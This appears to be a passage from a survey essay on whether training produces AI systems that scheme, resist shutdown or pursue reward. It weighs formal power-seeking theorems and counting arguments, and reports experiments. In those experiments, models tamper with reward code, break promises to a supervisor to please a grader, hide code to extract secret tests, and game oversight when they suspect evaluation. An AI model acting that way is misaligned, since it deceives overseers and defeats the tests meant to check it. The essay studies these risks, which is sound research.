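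Mallen and Shlegeris's model narrows the list of candidates but doesn't supply that prior, and they give no weights for the considerations that bear on it. Pretraining favours whatever the network already tends to do. Simplicity may favour fitness-seeking and scheming, because one general aim could take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones. Scheming is also compatible with a vast number of long-term goals, which some people count in its favour. Speed counts against scheming, because working out that a distant goal requires good test results takes more steps than trying to pass the tests. A schemer that only has to earn reward might also gradually lose the parts of the network that would make it do anything else.

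The motivations that training selects also depend on how varied the training is. When a system faces a new task where its narrow habits fail but it can work out what would earn reward, training strengthens its more general motivations. But if developers use only a few reward functions, one narrow aim for each may be enough.

Developers can break some of these ties after training. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, a developer credibly offers the system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward accepts, even if it knows the developer will then retrain it. A system that wants influence after deployment refuses, and so does a competent schemer. If developers keep adjusting their training until a system passes, they may end up with a system that has the motivations they intended, or with a schemer that recognizes the test.

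The model also treats training as a single repeated episode, so it can't represent cases where early updates determine what the system later tries. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this kind of path dependence plausible and accept that their model would be of little use in such cases. A 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how a system's motivations could change as it reflects on them, or as many copies influence one another through shared memory. This omission may matter more. Most of these changes would happen after deployment, when the original training reward may no longer apply.

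## Counting reward functions and the choice of a measure

Mallen and Shlegeris's model gives no prediction without a prior over motivations, and the power-seeking theorems have a similar gap. The theorems show that most reward functions favour staying on, but to get a probability that a trained system stays on, we also need a measure, which assigns a weight to each reward function.

Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states. It keeps running in nine of them and is shut down in the other. It goes to the state with the highest reward.

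| Measure | Chance of shutdown |
|---|---|
| Equal weight on every member of an orbit (all the reshufflings of one reward function) | 10% |
| Independent rewards, each uniform between 0 and 1 | 10% |
| Equal weight on all goals that fit the training data, if training visited none of the ten states | 10% |
| Weight according to what training actually produces | $w$, the share of training runs whose agent shuts down |

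Those three measures all give 10% because they treat the ten states as interchangeable (leaving ties aside), so the answer depends on how someone lists the states. If the list has only two entries, "on" and "off", equal weight gives shutdown 50%. If the list keeps the other nine states but splits shutdown into 91 versions that differ only in the time on a stopped clock, shutdown gets 91%.

The share $w$ doesn't change with the list. Suppose training is $b$ times as likely to produce an agent that prefers shutdown as one that prefers any particular one of the nine alternatives. Then

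$$w=\frac{b}{b+9}$$

which is 10% if $b$ is 1, 50% if $b$ is 9, and 90% if $b$ is 81. Splitting each way of staying on into ten finer ones gives 90 alternatives, but each is then a tenth as likely as before. So $b$ rises tenfold and $w$ stays the same. The number of alternatives is informative only together with an estimate of $b$, and the theorems don't supply one.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares this problem to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it is drawn at right angles to a radius through a random point on that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies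 how the line is drawn.

One reader objected that the choice of measure hardly matters for AI, because human-friendly goals would get a tiny share under almost any reasonable measure. The essay's author replied with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could build an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train AI systems.

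### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar count only goals that training could not have ruled out, which brings the count one step closer to the real training process. A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if the trained agent's action is optimal under it in every state the agent visited in training. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

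The agent then reaches a state it never visited in training. One action always leads to shutdown, which is also new to the agent, and the other actions lead elsewhere. Rewards are never negative, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.

A recurrent state is one that some policy keeps returning to with certainty. Let $V$ be the expected number of discounted visits to such a state, under a policy that goes there from the new state and keeps returning:

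$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the agent is in the recurrent state $s_{\text{rec}}$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The proof requires $V$ to be greater than 1, which is true of every reachable recurrent state if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. If the agent first arrives on the third step and returns every second step, $V$ is $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, so $\gamma$ must be above about 0.71.

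Now suppose that some training-compatible goal makes shutdown optimal, with a reward of $r_{\text{off}}$ for shutdown and $r_{\text{rec}}$ for the recurrent state. Shutting down earns $r_{\text{off}}$, and returning to the recurrent state earns at least $V r_{\text{rec}}$ (leaving out a discount that applies to both). Since shutdown is optimal and $V$ is above 1, $r_{\text{off}}$ must be larger than $r_{\text{rec}}$. Swap the two rewards, and the recurrent state earns at least $V r_{\text{off}}$ while shutdown earns only $r_{\text{rec}}$:

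$$V r_{\text{off}}\;>\;r_{\text{off}}\;>\;r_{\text{rec}}$$

After the swap, shutdown is no longer optimal. The proof has to exclude the case where every reachable state has a reward of zero, because the swap then changes nothing. The agent visited neither of the two states involved during training, so the swap leaves the training rewards unchanged, and Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also training-compatible.

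If $n$ recurrent states have $V$ above 1, there are $n$ possible swaps, each of which moves the high reward to a different state. By the retargetability theorem, for each compatible goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown, at least $n$ lead it to avoid shutdown. An agent whose goal is drawn uniformly from the compatible goals therefore avoids shutdown with probability at least $n/(n+1)$, which is 90% for nine such states.

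The true figure can be far higher. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, let the rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the agent step straight into any of nine states and stay there. Staying in a state with reward $r$ is worth $10r$, so shutdown is optimal only if its single reward is more than ten times as large as every other. The chance of that is

$$\int_0^1\left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^{9}dx=10^{-10}$$

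If the agent collected the reward for shutdown at every later step, which is the convention for Off in Turner and colleagues' map, the chance would be one in ten rather than one in ten billion.

### How the theorem's assumptions compare with real training

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. Some matter much more than others.

The theorem assumes that training gives the agent a goal equivalent to a reward function over states, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. If we thought there was a 60% chance of such a goal, nine recurrent states would guarantee only a 54% chance of avoiding shutdown, because the theorem doesn't apply to the other 40% of cases.

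The hardest assumption to accept is that the goal is drawn uniformly from the compatible set, and CoinRun, the paper's own example, is evidence against it. Under a uniform draw, the rewards of unvisited states are independent of everything the agent learned, so if a new level had a hundred places to stop, the agent would head for the end wall about 1% of the time. Langosco and colleagues' agents generally ran to the end wall because of their training.

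The paper also assumes that no training state is reachable from the new state. A weaker assumption would do, because the swap only requires the recurrent state itself to be unvisited in training. Training states would then not count towards $n$. But the proof also needs a condition on reaching the new state from training states, which the paper doesn't list. Suppose the training task gives a reward of 1 per step forever, worth 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and an action that the agent never took leads to the new state. If shutdown there gives a reward of 5, the goal fits the training behaviour, because 5 is less than 10. After the swap, a recurrent state gives a reward of 5 at every step, worth about 40 after discounting for the steps needed to reach it. The agent should then have taken the untried action in training, so the new goal doesn't fit. The conclusion holds if training states and new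 states are entirely separate, as they would be if the agent starts in a new level. It also holds if "optimal" means best among the behaviours that training covered.

The theorem also requires that shutdown be new to the agent. If training included shutdown, the reward for shutdown could no longer be swapped freely, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Developers can make this premise false by training on shutdown directly, though that doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept shutdown in other circumstances.

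Optimality matters less here than it did for the earlier theorems. In the example with nine states, an agent willing to lose 5 points, half of the highest possible return, would find shutdown acceptable in only about 0.5% of cases. The result holds even for such an agent because the loss from shutdown occurs only once. The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues its goal competently in a situation unlike any it has met.

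Strictly, a machine with any risk of permanent breakdown has no recurrent working state. The argument is easy to fix, because the swap only requires $V > 1$, and a one-in-a-million risk per step barely changes $V$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad calls facts about reshuffled rewards "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do with other values has no direct bearing on its behaviour. A defender of the theorems would have to add that the agent could easily have ended up with the other values, which Thorstad doubts. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber's values, but he doesn't think he avoided having them only by luck. If we add blackmail and murder, 18 of the 24 ways to rank the four outcomes put a crime first, but he is no more likely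 to commit one.

The best reply is that we know a great deal about how people acquire values and much less about how a new training method instils them. Krakovna and Kramar also count only goals that the training rewards don't distinguish, which makes it more plausible that the agent could have had a different one. But a person who has learned not to rob people will usually apply the lesson to blackmail without being taught to, whereas drawing rewards uniformly for unvisited states assumes that nothing learned in training carries over to them.

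Thorstad (2024) objected to "designer neutrality" in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about what designers do, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgment. We want to know what is likely once they have used it. He grants that choosing a good reward function may be hard, but says that this claim needs its own argument.

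Thorstad's Dreamland, the network of harmless states that replaces Off, is another form of the stopped-clock trick. Counting all the dream states as one, because the agent sorts no parcels in any of them, would undo the trick. But by the same rule, nine ways of working that sort equally many parcels would also count as one, and reward functions would split evenly between staying on and turning off instead of mostly favoring staying on. The count would also depend on which differences training has taught the agent to care about.

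Thorstad also argues that language models understand human morality too well to make the gross errors that arguments for catastrophe require. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognize the right answer to a direct question, but weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task when nobody asks the question.

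### What holds without a uniform measure

Other philosophers have asked how much can be proved from weaker assumptions about an agent's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. Each way the world could turn out gets a score. The scores are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. They need not be uniformly distributed.

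Gallow also lets the agent care about how an outcome comes about, so no two actions lead to exactly the same world. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, so if its only options are shutdown and staying on, it is equally likely to choose either. With $n$ actions, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three.

Gallow finds three biases in this model. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action's expected score is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages vary less than single scores, so a gamble is less likely to have the highest expected score. Suppose two actions have certain results and a third leads with equal probability to four different worlds. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the agent chooses each certain action about 36% of the time and the gamble about 28%.

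Another bias is towards an agent keeping its present desires. In Gallow's example, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two prizes, but if it changes them it will certainly take the first. Keeping them is better if either of the two outcomes then available scores higher than the one that follows from changing them, which has a two-thirds chance when all three scores come from the same distribution. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues against the general principle that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

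The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. If ten prizes come up one at a time and taking one ends the game, an agent with random desires has a 10% chance of preferring the first prize to the other nine, and so of taking it. This resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it isn't a bias towards survival. If the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again, it is likely to play, because playing offers more possible later choices. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

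In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney drops the requirement that scores be independent. Some of his results don't require counting utility functions. If one option lets the agent bring about every lottery over outcomes that another does, and others too, it is at least as good for every utility function and better for some. If its set of lotteries also extends beyond the smaller set in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers it. Survival meets the first condition if an agent that stays on can, by doing nothing, get whatever would have followed its destruction.

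These results hold under any measure and any training process, as long as the agent maximizes expected utility and cares only about outcomes. But as Tarsney acknowledges, real options rarely contain one another in this way. Most choices open some possibilities and close others.

Tarsney compares options that don't overlap by relabeling the outcomes, which requires assuming symmetry, meaning that any assignment of utilities is as likely as any reshuffling of it. Training is supposed to break that symmetry by making some outcomes more attractive than others. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

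Symmetry alone doesn't settle every choice either. Tarsney describes an agent that can either eliminate one outcome and leave the rest equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, an agent that assigns utility 1 to nine of them and 0 to the tenth eliminates the bad one, for an expected utility of 1 rather than the 11/12 it would get by boosting a good one. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest boosts that outcome, for 1/4 rather than the 1/9 it would get by eliminating another. Shuffling the utilities among the outcomes changes neither choice, so equal weight within an orbit gives a 100% chance of eliminating for the first orbit and 0% for the second. With independent uniform utilities, the chance is about 11%. No ranking of the options by power could predict all these choices.

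### Counting behaviours and counting programs

Belrose and Pope (2024) attack this style of reasoning most directly, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticize an argument that Carlsmith discusses in a report on scheming. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

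Belrose and Pope reply that the same kind of counting wrongly predicts that trained networks will fail on new data. By that reasoning, a network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, but one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on new data, so there are "more" memorizers and training should produce one. In one experiment they cite, a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems did well on new ones. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ functions fit the training data perfectly, and almost none of them can add. Failure was possible, since other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data.

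According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. They point out that the principle gives any event a 50% probability if the only possibilities we list are that it happens and that it doesn't.

They also doubt that trained systems have the kind of goal that the argument counts. A hospital planner might use a language model to propose many surgical plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more proposals, the planner would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It would not become a schemer bent on avoiding lawsuits. The whole system need not pursue the goal that one of its components uses to score options.

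Steven Byrnes replied to the essay that the parody should have counted programs or parameter settings, because many of them can produce the same behaviour. Such a count favours simple rules. Suppose every program is 20 bits long. A rule that takes 8 bits to specify leaves 12 bits free, so 4,096 programs implement it. A rule that takes 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 32 do. Memorizing a long list of sums takes far more bits than a rule for addition, so counting programs leads us to expect networks to generalize.

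This reply defeats the parody, but it also changes the original argument. Suppose the intended goal and nine unintended ones all fit the training data. If each takes 15 bits to specify, the intended goal gets 10% of the programs. If the intended goal takes only 12 bits, it gets eight times as many programs as each of the others, and its share rises to 47%. Another participant in the discussion therefore asked what counting still contributes once we weight goals by simplicity. In this example, the number of rivals still matters, but a three-bit error in estimating their complexity matters about as much.

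Nobody knows those complexities for the goals of a large network. Carlsmith finds that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how gradient descent selects for it. A common definition is the length of the code needed to write an algorithm, but that length depends on the programming language. For a neural network, the architecture takes the place of the language, and the experiments on parameter volume showed that the optimizer can matter too.

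Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody doesn't justify so low a figure, because the failure of an argument for scheming isn't evidence that scheming is rare. The figure has to come from their other claims, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue. These claims could be right, but the essay covers them only briefly and reports no test of them on scheming itself.

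### Evidence that would fix the measure

Researchers could measure the share $w$, at least for small systems, by training many agents with the same method and different random seeds, giving each the choice about shutdown in a new setting, and counting how many resist. If none of 100 independent runs resisted, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of resistance was below about 3%. For large language models, repeating all of pretraining a hundred times would be far too expensive. Repeating only the later stages would be cheaper, but all the copies would share any tendencies of the one pretrained model.

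Such an experiment would also test the uniform measure directly. If nine ways of staying on were interchangeable, the runs would be spread roughly evenly among them. If nearly all the runs ended up in the same one, as they did with the end wall in CoinRun, the result would depend mostly on the inductive bias and very little on the number of ways.

Another test would be to change the number of alternatives. With equal weights, going from nine ways of staying on to eighteen should lower the rate of shutdown from 10% to about 5%. If the rate didn't change, the agents would be treating the added states as equivalent to the existing ones, and the modeller's list would be too fine. Researchers could also vary how often shutdown occurs in training and measure how quickly $w$ rises, which would show how easily developers can shift the weights.

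Each of these measurements applies to one training method and one kind of situation. An agent's response to being switched off in a grid world is poor evidence about a language model that manages a company's servers. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, and the measured share would then be accurate only for tests.

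## Whether trained policies pursue reward

The power-seeking theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In 2022 Turner, who had helped prove the best known of them, argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents with that goal.

He points out that reward in a policy gradient method sets the size and direction of each update, so a high reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, even if they had nothing to do with reward. Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the parts of its network that recognize rubbish and move its arm. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it still has no motive to press it, because no update has ever strengthened an attempt to reach the button. It may even have a motive to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train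 the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot rewarded by a button press, for example, would have to prefer a dirty room with the button pressed to a clean room with it unpressed. This definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. Turner allows that trained agents may care about reward to some extent, but he doubts that it will be their main motive. He recommends that designers stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and instead ask what each reward strengthens.

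One objection is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should produce policies that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things. Similarly, the CoinRun agents earned a reward for coins but learned to run to the right.

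The convergence theorems for Q-learning seem to count against Turner's argument, because a learner that keeps trying every action forever must discover the button's value. Turner answers that real agents don't explore like that. He compares them to a person who never tries an intensely pleasurable drug available only on the other side of the world. The earlier calculation for two actions supports him, since policy gradient is extremely slow to learn an action that the policy almost never takes, even if that action gives more reward.

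Turner later added a note limiting the 2022 argument to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without planning in a model of the environment. He accepts that AIXI, an idealized agent that has unlimited computing power and plans directly for reward, would maximize reward, but he doesn't think real training approaches AIXI.

### Replies to Turner

Another alignment researcher answered that a policy with a good understanding of the world may score best by working out what will earn reward. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of good answers. A policy that always does the task as intended earns 98% of the available reward. A policy that gives whatever answer it expects the grader to accept, and is right 99% of the time, earns 99%, so training favours it. If it were right only 97% of the time, training would favour the first policy. This can happen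 without a button within the policy's reach, because the grader makes mistakes on ordinary tasks.

Turner objected that this argument explains why gradient descent should favour a policy that pursues reward, but not how it would find one. A network that learns to leave a maze has to represent walls and exits, but not the place in memory that stores its reward. He also described an agent that has always earned 1 point for raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it can avoid that change by staying out of the maze. A critic replied that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the 100 points, and would pursue them.

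The agent takes the blueberry if it scores its plans by predicted reward, but not if it scores them by expected raspberries. The reply about grading errors is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on an unusual act of exploration. But a collection of narrower habits could exploit the same errors, as in Mallen and Shlegeris's model, so a high score wouldn't prove that a policy was thinking about its grader.

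Planning programs such as AlphaZero, which combines search with a network's estimates, are the clearest candidates for systems that optimize reward. Turner argued that most of AlphaZero's strength doesn't come from searching on the reward itself, and that it may pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training, such as capturing pieces. A critic replied that with enough search the program reaches the ends of games, where the actual result replaces the network's guess. Go programs of this type give up territory when ahead to make the win safer, because the reward depends on winning, not the margin. Zhou and Riis's Nim program shows how much search can be needed, since it still hadn't chosen the winning move in a very small game after millions of search steps.

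A program that searches well chooses its moves for the result that the reward measures. Turner's test reveals little about such a program, because the program models only the board and its search can't include ways to record a win without winning.

A third reply is that researchers may select for reward-maximizing agents even if gradient descent doesn't, because they keep the algorithms that earn high reward and abandon the others. Turner thought this pressure was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. The pressure also comes mostly from benchmarks where an agent has to do the task to earn the reward, so an agent that would prefer the reward by itself has no advantage.

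### Gaming a test and valuing the score

Language models have since become notorious for passing tests without doing the intended task, and people asked Turner whether this "reward hacking" proved him wrong. He replied in a later essay that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. Specification gaming means scoring well through an unintended solution, for example by writing the expected test results into a program. Reward optimization means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the highest possible number. He considers nearly all observed cases to be specification gaming.

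A model's written reasoning often doesn't show whether or why it pursues reward. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its pretraining text. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. OpenAI quotes a model that decides how to answer a survey about power-seeking based on what will maximize its "final reward", but the model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

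Turner also withdrew part of his original case. In 2022 he argued that an agent would acquire other motives before it knew anything about reward, as children come to love their friends long before they learn about the brain. But language models are pretrained on text about reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. If pretraining raised the starting probability of a reward-directed action from one in a million to one in a hundred, the calculation for two actions implies that the policy would learn it about nine thousand times faster. Turner adds that models may have learned the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and may imitate it.

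He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to meet three conditions:

- The system chooses a higher reward signal without the task over the task without it more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach the system to maximize reward.
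- The system tries to influence the signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it.

A second prediction concerns a stronger result, which would also need evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from stereotypes about AI. Researchers could provide that evidence by repeating the result in a model trained on no text about AI, by removing the stereotypes, or by tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

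The third condition is narrower than Turner's own definition. A system that regularly abandoned its task for a better score, but never interfered with the scoring, would be a reward optimizer by the 2022 test but would not falsify the prediction.

Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment by Denison and colleagues, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, from flattering users about politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave it a task where it could edit what appeared to be the code for its own reward. Turner cites 8 cases of tampering in 33,000 trials. Denison and colleagues reported 45 in 32,768, or about 0.14%, and none in 100,000 trials with a model that hadn't been trained on those tasks.

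The higher tampering rate is still tiny, so it supports Turner's claim that the model almost never tampered. But the comparison suggests that practice at gaming easy tasks made tampering more likely. Most tasks give a model no access to its reward code, so a low rate of tampering is weak evidence about how strongly it pursues a high score on those tasks.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

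Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measure reward-seeking, by which they mean acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's. The grader can be the process that assigns reward in training, or an evaluator or monitor in later use.

The researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader's preferences by training them further on invented news articles, memos and textbooks. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because models often treat such a statement as a trick. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the conflict between the grader's preferences and the user's as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style.

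The first attempts implanted one preference at a time and failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European Union law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and changed its style. The same kind of inference could make a model whose only goal is to help its user look like a reward-seeker.

The solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model reads that the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ and that a second authority $D$, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. Another copy reads the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's work shows the feature, the measure is

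$$R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

A positive gap means behaviour follows the grader more than the other authority. For each feature and pair of authorities, each copy trained on 9,200 documents, half about one authority and half about the other. The documents describe what the authorities prefer but never how AI models respond, so a model can't produce the gap by imitating AI models in the text.

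In the promise-breaking test mentioned earlier, an agent needs a restricted editing tool to finish a programming task, and can get permission to use it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late copy of o3.

| Copy of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Broke promise when the preferences are reversed | Gap |
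|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the early copy, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first set of beliefs as under the second. In the late copy, they were about 68 times as high. A test in which the model is pressured to falsify regulatory reports gave a similar pattern.

The late copy already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. The documents that convinced it the grader rewarded honesty got it to keep its promise, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. In the early copy, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made the subject more prominent.

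The researchers ran a larger version with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They used 14 coding evaluations and four copies of o3 from different points in the training run. On average across the evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over users, leadership and EU law grew from the earliest copy to the latest, with a probability above 99.9% in each case. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. Results from individual evaluations were more mixed. In one that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and user more likely shrank than grew.

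They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents don't mention altering tests, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b more than that one way to cheat. The difference between the two models also fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

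### Controls and limits

To check that their method detects the right thing, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measured gaps always favoured the authority that the version had been trained to please. But on the other three evaluations, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning. That is plausible, but it makes the absolute size of a gap hard to interpret. Changes between copies of o3 are better evidence, since every copy was given the same documents.

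Later copies could also have a larger gap because they recalled the documents more often while working. To test this, the researchers kept only the answers whose written reasoning correctly recalled what an authority wanted. The average gap in the grader's favour still grew against each of the other authorities, with a probability of at least 99.7% in each case. But in ten of the evaluations this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early copy's answers, so the check had little data from early training. The gap also grew when the researchers compared answers with similar lengths of reasoning. When asked directly, every copy could identify what the grader preferred.

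The late copies may also have come to associate graders with programming more strongly, as better programmers would. The ten evaluations with moral conflicts make this less likely, but the researchers haven't tested a conflict between the grader and another authority on code, such as Python's official style guide. All the evidence about growth during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues doubt that invented documents will keep working on models that are better at examining their own beliefs. A model that recognized the documents as invented might show no gap even if it cared a great deal about its grader.

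### What the o3 results imply for Turner's claim

By the broader definition, o3 became more reward-seeking during training. That definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval in order to avoid retraining or gain influence later, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a credible offer of reward for doing something harmful might distinguish them. One researcher who had studied the model was pessimistic about such tests. Almost any exchange that touched on reward set off long reasoning about the purpose of the situation, with layers of guesses about what the model's makers wanted it to think, and this reasoning could be interpreted in nearly any way.

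The 9% result comes closer to Turner's own test than the 87% result does. When the late copy broke its promise for a grader that rewarded completion, it both completed the task and got the expected reward. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task, and the leadership's approval with it, for the expected reward. It may have chosen reward over the task, but keeping the promise was also honest, so honesty could have been the motive instead.

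In a clearer example, a user asked a late copy for a random odd number, and a block of data attached to the request described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript for illustration, so it isn't evidence of a reliable preference. In their tests that stated what the grader rewarded in the prompt or the files, the early and late copies acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. Turner's prediction requires a rate above 70% and attempts to influence the reward signal itself, which the paired-belief experiments didn't measure.

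In o3, beliefs about the grader became more influential as training continued. The results weaken the view that a policy starts thinking about reward too late for training to strengthen those thoughts.

### Released models in 2026

The copies of o3 had no safety training, unlike released models. In an online discussion of the o3 work, two participants agreed that safety training removes or at least hides some of the drive for a high score, and that further reinforcement learning probably brings it back. They couldn't tell how much of the drive safety training removes and how much it hides.

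Anthropic has looked for awareness of grading in its models' internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor of this activity detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. According to Anthropic's system card, however, the changes were mostly in style and presentation, suppression caused no serious misbehaviour, and the representation was less active in ordinary use than in training. The paper classes these as findings about awareness of graders, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

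The evaluation organization METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to extract information about secret tests. This is specification gaming aimed at the grader, but a model whose goal was just to finish its assignments might do the same.

The next major model, Astra, looks much better on such measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

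A model that respects limits would get these results, and so would one that expects a grader to check them. OpenAI tries to detect the second kind by looking for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model's work. If the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test means, OpenAI counts it as "oversight gaming". One critic of the card points out that Sol metagamed in nearly every run of a test that tempted it to misbehave. Both measures rely on the model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. A fall in either measure could therefore mean that the model thinks less about its graders, or only that it writes about them less.

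People who use Claude Opus disagree about similar behaviour in ordinary work. In the discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant complains that Opus tries to make its work look successful, readily agrees that the user dislikes this, then carries on. The participant argues that a model trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking the user was satisfied, should change course once it understood, and concludes that Opus is obeying an "overpowering urge". Another replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cites the o3 results. Turner's account predicts such an urge, a habit that reward strengthened and that now runs whether or not it serves any goal. But a model could also ignore the user because it is trying to please the grader it learned about in training, and a conversation with the user wouldn't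 reveal which explanation is correct.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when developers reward misbehaviour during training, sorts such cases more finely. A user claims to be one of the model's graders, and a second model reads the first model's private reasoning. It records separately whether the first model mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader's wishes as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a test. A model can notice a grader without acting on the grader's wishes, and one that suspects a test may refuse the request in order to please a different grader, the one it imagines is running the test.

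## Whether trained models have coherent preferences

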